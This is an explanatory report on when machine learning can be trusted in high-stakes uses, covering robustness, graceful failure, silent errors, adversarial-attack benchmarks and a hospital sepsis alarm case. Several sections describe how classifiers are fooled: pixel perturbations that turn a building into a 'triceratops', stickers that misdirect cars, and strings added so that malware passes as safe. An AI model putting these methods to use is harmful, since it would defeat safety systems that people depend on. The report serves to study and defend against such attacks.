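# When to rely on machine learning in high-stakes settings: robustness and graceful failure

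## What the guidance says and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples, instead of developers writing them by hand. It underlies speech recognition, web search and machine translation. It is also now used in medical screening, driving, cyberdefence and setting bail, where a wrong output can harm someone's health or deprive them of their liberty. Several research organisations have tried to tell policymakers when to accept that risk.

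Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, advised policymakers in *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* to be cautious about machine learning wherever accuracy really matters. They should remain cautious until research on robustness has come much further or there are other grounds for confidence that a model will fail gracefully. Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or surroundings differ from those of its training and testing, whether by accident or because someone intended it. Graceful failure is failure that people or equipment detect in time and that leads to a state with limited harm, such as a handover to a person, a slower mode or a safe stop.

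The "or" in CSET's guidance means that a system needs either robustness or graceful failure before anyone may rely on it. The guidance is easy to misread as requiring both, which would be much stricter.

### How a model learns, and what its test score measures

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. According to *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a CSET primer for policymakers, a model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. Developers set the parameters by training the model on examples with known answers, such as photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog". An algorithm runs each photograph through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model sorts most of the photographs correctly, and usually new ones as well.

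This procedure doesn't separate the patterns the developers want from the ones they don't. If most of the dogs in the collection are standing on grass, the model learns to treat grass as evidence of a dog. The procedure also produces no code that anyone could read to learn what the model will do in a given situation. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of automatic braking. With conventional software, the designer decides in advance how the car responds to each combination of radar signal and speed, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions. A learned system determines the response during use, after testing and certification are over.

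Developers test a model by counting its errors on data they held back from training. This is a sound check against memorising but a much weaker check on performance in use because, as Lohn points out, the held-back examples almost always come from the same pool as the training examples. A score of 98% means that the model gets 98% right on examples like those it was trained on.

The data a model meets in use often differ from its training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless. Tim Rudner and Helen Toner's 2021 CSET brief on robustness gives the example of a neural network that has learned to recognise cats and dogs from black-and-white pictures. It will probably cope with colour ones, but it cannot recognise a fish if it has never had one in training. People cannot always predict which changes will affect a model's performance. *Creating an AI Testbed for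 Government*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites devices for detecting a collapsed lung that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. They were highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at a second, where the patients were demographically different. *Import AI 223* (Clark, 2020) summarises a large Google study that found weaknesses affecting robustness in systems for vision and language as well as medical imaging and health records.

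Shift can also happen slowly in one place. In 2008 Google researchers noticed that searches about flu tracked the illness region by region, and they built a model that used the searches to predict outbreaks. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was. Google tried several times to fix it, then quietly dropped it in 2015. Google has released few details, so the cause is partly guesswork, but CSET suspects that people had begun to search differently, in part because Google had changed its own product. Testing the model on held-back data from 2008 could not have revealed the problem, because the searches that led to the wrong predictions had not happened yet.

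Testing has another limit, even when conditions in use match those in testing. Arnold and Toner (2021) note in *AI Accidents* that companies often validate a model by checking a small sample of its decisions by hand. This may show that the system behaves acceptably on average, but it gives no confidence about extreme cases, where the worst accidents tend to happen.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

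The stakes depend on the consequences of a wrong output. New Lines Institute (2026), in a policy report on machine learning, counts an application as safety-critical if a failure during operation would harm individuals, the public or the environment. CSET uses a broader definition that includes bail decisions, where the harm is to liberty and fairness. It treats services like machine translation as low-stakes because new data constantly arrive to correct the model and no single output matters much.

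Engineers grade the stakes more finely. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, which Lohn describes in his paper on brittleness, rates each possible malfunction by the severity of the injuries, how often the dangerous situation comes up, and how easily someone can control the outcome. A fault that threatens life in a common situation is class D, the strictest, if the driver can hardly do anything about it. If the driver can easily control it, the same fault drops to class B, for which Lohn's approximate figures allow about ten times as many failures per hour. An airbag that goes off by itself is a class D fault, while the loss of both rear lights is only class A, the mildest. Safety engineering therefore already tolerates more failures when someone has a real chance to intervene, an idea that the debate about machine learning sometimes treats as new.

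### The case for caution, and Lohn's amendment

CSET urges caution because, as the overview that opens its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* explains, nobody can yet validate modern machine learning the way engineers validate the control systems of aircraft and cars, using established mathematics to ensure an extremely low chance of failure. Many machine learning systems therefore cannot be used without some risk of meeting an unforeseen scenario. The overview defines robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, which is broader than the definition given above. For example, a car that pulls over when fog blinds its cameras is robust under the broad definition because it stays within safe limits, but under the narrow one it lacks robustness to fog and fails gracefully, since it has stopped driving. The two options joined by CSET's "or" are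 distinct only under the narrow definition.

CSET offers rules of thumb for judging where the danger is greatest. Models do worst against opponents who gain by misleading them, as in cyberdefence, intelligence work or fraud detection. Even there, the harm from failure varies, since a poacher who evades the model today may still be caught next month, while a brief failure on a battlefield can be catastrophic. Models also do badly when a proxy suddenly stops tracking what it stood for. The COVID-19 death forecasts of the Institute for Health Metrics at the University of Washington, which many policymakers adopted, were repeatedly wrong. New policies kept changing how many people fell ill and who got tested, so both the target and the input data kept shifting. The models that stayed reliable mostly forecast only five days ahead.

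One of CSET's examples illustrates how fast automated reliance can spread an error, but it is poor evidence about how learned models fail. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index lost $136 billion in value before recovering three minutes later. CSET suspects that trading algorithms caused the drop because they rated the tweet as reliable, but it concedes that the full story is unknown and that the software was a precursor of machine learning.

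Lohn is more pessimistic about the technology but would permit more uses of it. In *Hacking AI* he argues that every machine learning model is open to attack and that defenders appear to be losing. One threat he describes is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. He doesn't want machine learning prohibited, but thinks policymakers should weigh the risks against the benefits in each case. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack a film recommender, for example, while national security systems have well-funded enemies. Because he sees little hope of fixing the model itself, he looks for robustness in the surrounding system, through redundant components and opportunities for human intervention.

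Lohn's example is a sticker on a stop sign that makes a car's vision model misclassify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack is easy, but it does damage only if the car then drives into a busy intersection. The car's map may show that junctions of this sort have stop signs, its laser may detect crossing traffic, and the cars ahead may be braking. With this other information, the car can still stop even though the vision model is no less fragile. Lohn adds that a capable attacker may defeat several components at once or find the one on which all the others depend.

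Others doubt that robust models are worth their drawbacks. CSET itself, writing about cyberdefence in December 2021, acknowledged that techniques for making models harder to deceive often make them less accurate. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks and their real-world occurrence, concludes that many of the threats do not justify this loss of accuracy, because an attack is unlikely or a safeguard outside the model works better. The survey still names cases in which the concern is warranted, and its argument covers only deliberate attacks, not changes that occur without an attacker, such as the arrival of new patients at a hospital.

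CSET qualified its warning with "at least for now." Models have improved greatly since then, but in March 2026 the New Lines Institute still judged that reliability problems sharply limit what machine learning can contribute in safety-critical work.

### How often a system fails, and what happens when it does

Lohn's brittleness paper gives an idea of how far machine learning is from meeting the first half of CSET's condition, that failures are rare enough. Industrial safety standards sort systems into levels that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates, though Lohn warns that this is a crude way to read them and that some standards give no failure rate for software faults. In aviation, the levels run from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion. The best image classifiers of 2020 still got more than one picture in a hundred wrong, even when a correct answer among the model's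 first five guesses counted as success. A system that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so to fail only once in a thousand hours it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. Classifiers have improved since 2020, but not by the five or six orders of magnitude required.

Proving such a rate is a separate problem. By a standard rule of statistics, a tester who wants 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in N hours needs about 3N hours of testing without a failure. The lowest aviation level therefore requires 3,000 hours, which is feasible, but the highest requires three billion hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine, and every hour would have to resemble the conditions of use.

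This is why the second half of the condition attracts engineers, who have long built reliable systems out of less reliable parts. It requires the failure to show itself, however, and machine learning is badly placed here. A wrong output that carries no sign of being wrong is a silent failure, and the usual design of a classifier makes such failures easy to produce. The network computes a raw score $y_i$ for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

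$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

If the cat-and-dog classifier is shown a fish, it might produce raw scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog (these numbers are invented). Softmax then gives cat a probability of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 95%, which looks like a confident prediction to anyone reading the output. This can happen because the probabilities must add up to one over the available classes, and "neither" is not one of them.

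In *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, Dymond (2021) considers the high confidence of a model's errors on unfamiliar data a bigger problem than the errors themselves. In older engineering, graceful degradation meant that a system with broken parts loses as little performance as possible. Dymond applies the term to machine learning, where it means keeping the drop in performance as small as possible as the data move further from the training distribution. On a graph of accuracy against distance from the training data, the curve slopes down gently if a system degrades gracefully and drops sharply if it is brittle.

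The same graph should also show the model's stated confidence. An operator has warning if confidence falls along with accuracy, but if accuracy drops from 95% to 60% while confidence stays at 95%, the failure is silent even though the decline is gradual. Dymond lists one direct measure of this problem, the E99 error, which is the error rate among answers to which the model assigns 99% certainty. If the model's confidence can be trusted, about 1% of those answers should be wrong.

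Researchers disagree about how steep the first curve is. Arnold and Toner hold that even small problems in the data can throw a system's results off completely, and the clearest cases come from deliberate attacks. A common classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building, as a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn changed the photograph in ways the eye can hardly detect, the classifier labelled it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. In the brittleness paper, however, Lohn disputes that neural networks are brittle in the usual sense. He reports that their performance declines smoothly as the inputs drift away from the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans.

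The two findings are compatible because Lohn's smooth curve is an average over many inputs that nobody chose maliciously, while the triceratops is a single input that someone searched for. Average accuracy can decline gradually while individual answers flip suddenly from right to wrong, and an opponent only needs to find inputs where that happens. Even without an opponent, a gradual decline can lead to large errors, as it did when Google's flu model reached double the true figure.

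The right alternative depends on the task. Dymond imagines a drone surveying a coast after a tsunami. If the terrain is unlike anything in its training data, the drone's vision system might report low confidence and recommend that people catalogue the area by hand. It might report only that the land is flooded, without identifying the kind of land underneath. Or its operators might label some of the new images and retrain it. The first option needs a fallback, which is the person, simpler program or safe state that takes over when the model fails or declines to answer.

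A fallback helps only if it is available when needed. Lohn observes that detecting unfamiliar inputs works well in driver-assistance systems because a driver is there to take control, but becomes less useful as automation increases and there is no longer a driver. Arnold and Toner add that people who work alongside a system that is usually right stop checking it, and sometimes fail to step in even when they notice something odd.

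### Two invented models

Ranking models by accuracy can mislead. In a made-up example, two models each make 100,000 decisions. Model A errs in 1% of them and flags 90% of its errors for a fallback, which leaves 100 errors unflagged. Model B errs half as often but flags only 20% of its errors, which leaves 400 unflagged.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors flagged | 900 | 100 |
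| Silent errors | 100 | 400 |

On an accuracy table B wins. In use it lets through four times as many errors that nobody catches. Whether that makes it the worse choice depends on what errors and flags cost:

$$\text{cost} = S \cdot c_s + F \cdot c_f$$

Here $S$ is the number of silent errors and $c_s$ is the harm each one does. $F$ is the number of flagged cases, and $c_f$ is the burden of sending one case to the fallback, including the delay, the staff time and the harm from the fallback's own mistakes. If every flagged case is a real error, A has a lower total than B whenever $c_s$ is more than about 2.7 times $c_f$, as it nearly always is in a high-stakes setting.

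But real flags also fall on correct answers, and each false flag costs $c_f$ as well. Say that B raises none and A raises some number $x$ among its 99,000 correct decisions. A remains the cheaper model only as long as

$$300\,c_s > (800 + x)\,c_f$$

If a silent error is as bad as ten referrals, B overtakes A once $x$ passes 2,200, which means false flags on 2.2% of A's correct decisions. If it is as bad as a hundred referrals, A can raise 29,200 false flags, on nearly 30% of its correct decisions, before B overtakes it. A model that flagged every decision would make no silent errors, but it would be useless.

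Even if A beats B, it is worth using only if it also beats the baseline, which is the performance of the people or older methods that the model would replace. The same test applies to B. Suppose the fallback is the same staff who used to decide every case, and that a flagged case takes them no more effort than an ordinary one. The baseline then costs $100{,}000\,c_f$. If there are no false flags, B is cheaper than the staff only if a silent error costs less than about 250 referrals, and A only if it costs less than 991. Between those two figures, it makes sense to rely on A but not B, even though A is less accurate. Above 991, the staff should keep deciding every case.

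That upper case is rarer than it sounds. Since $c_f$ includes the harm from the staff's own mistakes, a silent error can be as harmful as 991 referrals only if the staff make mistakes in fewer than about one in a thousand cases. A policymaker who does not know how often the present method fails cannot tell which side of the line a model falls on. Waiting for a better model also does harm where the present method is poor.

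The arithmetic is optimistic in at least two respects, because it treats the error rate and the flagging rate as fixed, though both come from tests on familiar data. Under distribution shift, errors become more common, and if the model stays overconfident, it also flags a smaller share of them. If A's error rate rises to 3% and its flagging rate falls to 50%, its silent errors increase from 100 to 1,500.

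It also treats a hundred silent errors as independent of one another. Lohn notes that the differences among human staff give some protection against everyone failing in the same way at once. Copies of one model have no such protection, which Arnold and Toner list among their risk factors for severe accidents. If a whole fleet of cars runs the same image recognition algorithm, a single flaw can make any of them crash, and a condition that triggers it, such as a change in the weather, may affect many of the cars at once.

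## Image recognition and the state of defences against attack

An attacker can make a classifier fail silently with very little work. Lohn used the common image classifier MobileNetV2, techniques others had published, and free computing time from Google to make the photograph of Healy Hall pass for a triceratops. He made many versions of the attack in one afternoon, each with at most 20 lines of code and a running time of about a second.

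An attack program of this kind works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would bring the answer closer to "triceratops". It nudges all the pixels accordingly, keeps each change within a set limit, and repeats.

The program drives up the model's confidence in the wrong answer, so operators can't use confidence to detect the error. Before the attack, the classifier's second and third guesses were palace (3.17%) and monastery (2.4%), which are reasonable for such a building. Afterwards they were barrow and sundial, at 0.005% each. If a person had checked every answer below 90% confidence, they would have seen the castle, at 85.8%, but not the triceratops, at 99.9%. Abstention, where a model declines to answer and passes the case to a fallback, doesn't protect against this attack if it depends on the model's own confidence.

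Lohn had an exact copy of the model, as if he had recovered a crashed spy drone and could design camouflage against others of its type. He thinks there is a good chance that the doctored picture would also fool classifiers he had no copy of, though it would be harder to make them answer "triceratops" in particular. Attacks can also use physical objects. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent published a video in which an inconspicuous sticker on the road made a self-steering Tesla veer to the left.

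### Measuring resistance to attack

A model's ordinary test score gives no hint of this weakness. Researchers measure it with robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still gets right under the worst change of a permitted size. For a model $f$ and $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

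Here $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, a single successful change scores the picture as 0. The usual measure of size is the largest change to any one pixel value. A limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, or about 3%.

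A toy example with invented numbers shows why such small changes do so much damage. A classifier tells dogs from cats in colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. A positive total means dog and a negative total means cat. Changing one value by 8/255 moves the total by only 0.0003, but an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that amount in the harmful direction moves it by 0.96.

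Suppose four test pictures have totals on the correct side of zero, by 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a fifth is on the wrong side by 0.4. The classifier gets the first four right, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Subtracting 0.96 from each margin leaves only two correct, for a robust accuracy of 40%. That figure would be 60% if the limit were 4/255 and 20% if it were 16/255, so a robust accuracy can be interpreted only if its $\epsilon$ is given.

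Calculating the worst change exactly is easy for this toy example but impractical for a large neural network, so testers use attack programs to search for it. The search can miss a change that fools the network, so the robust accuracy testers measure is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns. It amounts to solving two problems, one inside the other:

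$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that maximises the model's error $L$. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that worst error small. In practice, the training program alters each labelled picture in about ten small steps, then corrects the model on the altered version instead of the original.

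*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each step of adversarial training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step. The paper's best model also needed 500 million training samples, most of them computer-generated, for a benchmark that supplies 50,000. Adversarial training hardens the model against the image changes found by the search during training, but it does not guarantee robustness.

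Certified defences prove mathematically that, for a given picture, no change within the limit can alter the answer. In the toy example, this can be proved for the picture with a total of 2.0, because no permitted change can shift the total by more than 0.96. For a neural network, one method calculates the range of values that each layer could produce if the picture varied within the limit, and checks that the same class scores highest throughout the final range. Another method adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. If the majority is large enough, a theorem shows that no small change can overturn it.

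The ranges become looser with each layer, and the vote requires running the model many times. Exact proofs are mainly practical for small networks, such as those built for aircraft collision avoidance. A certificate shows that the answer will stay the same within the limit, not that the answer is right. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not cover a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

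### Why early claims fell apart

For years, developers tested their own defences and reported good results that did not last. A common cause was that the defence flattened or scrambled the slope of the model's error, which attack programs follow to find changes to an image that make the model fail. This could stop the program used in the test, but all the harmful changes still existed and a better program could find them.

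Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences meant to distinguish real progress from apparent progress. They test every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. They also exclude most defences that rely on randomness or hide the model's gradients, and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular entry.

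Almost all models scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original publications, according to the abstract of *RobustBench*. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the original scores were more than ten percentage points too high for most of the 50-odd models in that test. Some defences had almost no effect. A late-2020 version of *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists two, published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, that kept 0.28% and 0.26% of their accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for a model without any defence.

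Lohn was writing at the same time, and his description of defences as "easily defeated" was fair then. It is less fair to the best adversarially trained models since, whose scores have held up under standard tests. Scores still depend on the choice of attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one model scored 48.4% under a single well-known attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

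### Where the benchmarks stand

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a different kind of defence but still treats RobustBench as the reference benchmark and AutoAttack as the standard tool. RobustBench's main datasets are CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes such as frog and truck; CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes; and ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs in a thousand classes. The best ordinary scores come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with models without such defences.

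| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

The record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is slightly uncertain, because Bunzel gives 75.28% for a model that RobustBench's table lists at 73.10%. With either figure, the best defence fails on about a quarter of the pictures in a dataset that Bartoldson and colleagues call a "toy". On ImageNet, the best defence fails on four in ten pictures, even though the limit on the attacker's changes is half as large.

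Progress on defences has slowed. One of the earliest adversarially trained models, from 2018, scored 44% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The record reached almost 66% by late 2020, but took until 2024 to rise another eight points. The newest entries in RobustBench's tables also date from 2024. Defences may have stopped improving, or people may just be submitting fewer of them.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far the present approach can go by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% for CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their record model took somewhat over $10^{21}$. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they are extrapolated across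 many orders of magnitude from one family of networks, but they suggest that bigger computers alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

A perfect score on altered pictures may be impossible, even for people. Three people classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record model and got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would also have been right on every picture the model classified correctly, their overall score would be 90.46%. This is a rough estimate and probably too high, because all three were members of the research team and nobody had searched for changes that would fool them.

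Some of the errors come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer matched their labels. In some, the attack had turned one animal into a convincing picture of another, and most people made the same mistake as the model. Leaving out these 727 pictures raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%. The gap is still 17 points, so these pictures do not explain it.

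RobustBench also tests models on pictures with accidental defects such as noise and blur. The best CIFAR-10 model scores 92.78% on these, against 73.46% for an ordinary model. On ImageNet the best score is 67.55%, against 39.48% for an ordinary model. Training models to resist attacks, known as adversarial training, improves these scores on average, at least on CIFAR-10, but not reliably. In heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22% and 39%. A car maker that chose a model because it resists doctored road signs could therefore get one that performs worse in bad weather.

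The outlook for language models is no better. Auto-ART cites research on agents built from models that handle both text and images. When someone altered the inputs, the agents showed systematic weaknesses in connecting words with things in a picture and in using software tools. Bartoldson and colleagues suspect that if researchers cannot defend a classifier of tiny pictures, defending very large models may be impractical or even impossible. This argument relies on an analogy, and nobody has shown that the CIFAR-10 results carry over to text. Operators can also put other safeguards around a language model. Still, the argument gives no reason to expect the newer technology to mature first.

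### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Robust models usually do worse than ordinary models when nobody is attacking. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris, ordinary models use every pattern that helps them predict, including weak correlations that an attacker can easily disturb. Robust models don't use those correlations, so they lose the correct predictions that came with them.

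Developers' reports tend to make the loss of ordinary accuracy look small. In RobustBench's table, the record CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%, one point below the undefended model in the same table. But that undefended model is old, and the best ordinary models now reach 99.5%. The robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as those models do.

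Bunzel made this comparison systematically and found that robust ImageNet models trail the best ordinary model by 17.9 points on average. Much of that gap is due to the robust models' weaker designs, so he also compared each one with an ordinary model of the same design. The average gap was then 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because Bunzel found a direct match for all 30 models there, whereas he had to substitute a related design for more than half of the CIFAR-10 models.

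Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy looks avoidable. One RobustBench entry combines a robust model with an ordinary one. It correctly classifies 81.48% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, almost three points more than the record holder, but loses about one point of robust accuracy. No combination so far has eliminated the loss in ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which describes an add-on defence, reports lower ordinary accuracy as a common trade-off.

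### The case for waiting

Lohn's primer supplies most of the premises for CSET's advice to hold back. Retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new way to fool it, so attackers can move faster than defenders. Developers can't patch these weaknesses the way they patch ordinary software, and Lohn compares them to hardware flaws, which last as long as the equipment is in use. A defence may also work only against the kind of change it was built for. For example, a defence against attackers who limit the average change per pixel may do nothing against those who limit the largest change.

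The best defence on the leaderboard mostly delays an attacker who has time to prepare. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% amounts to protection against about three attacks in four only if the attacker has to use whichever picture comes up. An attacker who can choose among ten pictures needs just one that works. If the pictures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is $0.7371^{10}$, or about 5%, so the attacker succeeds about 95% of the time.

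### The reply: attack is often unlikely, and other protections are better

Raff and colleagues accept that the models are vulnerable to attack but doubt that most organisations would benefit from fixing them. They compare the expected harm from an ordinary model with that from a robust one. In their simplest case, an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and a mistake does equal harm whether or not an attacker caused it. Even a robust model that defeated every attack would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to do no more harm than the ordinary model. That allows a loss of less than one point of ordinary accuracy, and real robust models lose far more.

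The assumption that a robust model defeats every attack is much too kind to it. A more realistic version uses the measured robust accuracy $R$. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $z$ the loss in ordinary accuracy, and $k$ the harm from a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. The robust model then saves a fraction $R$ of the attacked inputs and loses a fraction $z$ of the others, so it pays only if

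$$k\,p\,R > (1-p)\,z$$

For ImageNet, $R$ is about 0.60, and $z$ is about 0.12 if the alternative is the best ordinary model. When all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only if more than 17% of inputs are attacks, a rate hardly any business faces. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about one input in 480, which a bank or an army might well face. The result depends almost entirely on $k$ and $p$, which are not shown on any leaderboard.

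Raff and colleagues argue that $p$ is usually close to zero. An attacker with complete knowledge of a model has probably already broken into the organisation and has easier options. Someone who wants to change a cancer diagnosis, for example, can edit the patient's record instead of altering the scan. Attackers with partial knowledge do much worse. In one realistic trial, they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

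Raff and colleagues also looked at eight incidents and demonstrations that others had presented as real-world attacks, and found that ordinary precautions would have dealt with most of them. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's facial recognition system and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. Elsewhere they recommend limiting who can submit inputs, retraining every few months so that prepared attacks become outdated, and having people check a random sample of the model's answers, which also gives an estimate of $p$.

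One of the eight cases did require a robust model. Researchers studied the antivirus program Cylance and worked out which pieces of text it treated as signs of harmless software. When they added that text to malicious files, the program classified the files as safe. Anyone could buy the product and examine it, so the company could not restrict attackers' access to it.

The weakest part of the reply is its estimate of $p$, the frequency of attacks. Raff and colleagues found few real attacks, but many could go unnoticed because a successful one produces a confident wrong answer that looks like any other answer. A success rate of 33% isn't reassuring either if the attacker can try again, since at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. The value of $p$ also changes. Raff and colleagues admit that once an organisation has closed the easier routes, fooling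 the model eventually becomes the easiest one left.

Their view that protection can come from outside the model has better support. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed the 2,629 pictures that fooled their record model to GPT-4, a general-purpose model of a quite different kind, and it got 44% of them right. When the two models gave different answers, operators would have had a warning that the first model's confidence could not provide. The test was favourable because nobody had tried to fool both models at once.

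### Where each argument holds

The case for waiting holds where an attacker can get a copy of the model or try repeatedly, and where one success does serious harm before anyone can react. Many military and intelligence uses meet these conditions, as do antivirus software and other products that attackers can buy and take apart. Raff and colleagues don't really disagree, since they say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others need robust models. But present robust models are too weak to make such uses safe, so these organisations can either wait or find a safeguard that works even when an attacker fools the model.

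The reply holds where few people would gain from an attack, where the operator controls who can submit inputs, or where an independent check catches the error before it does harm. In the last case, it is consistent with the second half of CSET's condition, because the surrounding system makes the failure graceful even though the model is fragile. Waiting for robust models would then bring little benefit, and it also does harm, which in driving may include deaths.

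### Signs that the research has matured

The advice "until the research matures" is useful only if someone can tell when the research has matured. If the curves of Bartoldson and colleagues are right, it may never mature with the present approach. Several measurements would show that it had.

The clearest sign of a mature defence would be closing the gap to human performance. Such a defence would score about 96% rather than 79% on CIFAR-10 pictures that still match their labels, and do comparably well on full-sized photographs. Lohn notes that defences which look promising on small handwritten digits often fail on large pictures, so success on a toy dataset alone would prove little. A mature defence would also have to lose only about one point of ordinary accuracy, rather than eight or more, which is roughly the loss that the first example from Raff and colleagues allows.

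Scores would also have to hold up over time. If outsiders with full knowledge of a new defence attacked it for two years and lowered its robust accuracy by no more than a point or two, that would be a clear break with the past. It would be even better if certified accuracy rose until it nearly matched the accuracy measured under attack. Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound, so when the two are close, a better attack can't lower the score much.

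Defences would need to withstand changes they were not trained on, including stickers, fog and small shifts in every pixel. A policymaker should also ask what share of successful attacks the system flags and how many legitimate inputs it flags by mistake, since RobustBench's tables give neither figure.

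## A hospital sepsis alarm that failed without warning

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis looks different from one patient to the next and doctors often recognise it late, so an alarm that gave them a few hours' notice would be very useful.

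### How the alarm came into wide use

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The records already held the vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders that the model uses. Hospitals also had reason to want an alarm, because federal agencies judge them on sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a survey in which more than half of US health systems used electronic alerts, nearly all of them for sepsis.

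The first version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic derived the weights from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculates every patient's score about every 15 minutes, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

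Epic claimed in its information sheet that the model had an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours, two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

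The AUC was 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the alarm went off in 18% of all stays but in only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the alarms were right. Scaled to 10,000 stays and rounded to the nearest ten, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 220 | 440 | 660 |
| No sepsis | 1,590 | 7,750 | 9,340 |
| Total | 1,810 | 8,190 | 10,000 |

The alarm misses two septic patients for each one it catches, and staff have to respond to about eight alarms to find one case. Most of the 220 septic patients it caught were already getting antibiotics in time. Doctors could have learned something from the alarm that they had not already acted on in only about 50 of these cases, or one for every 38 alarms.

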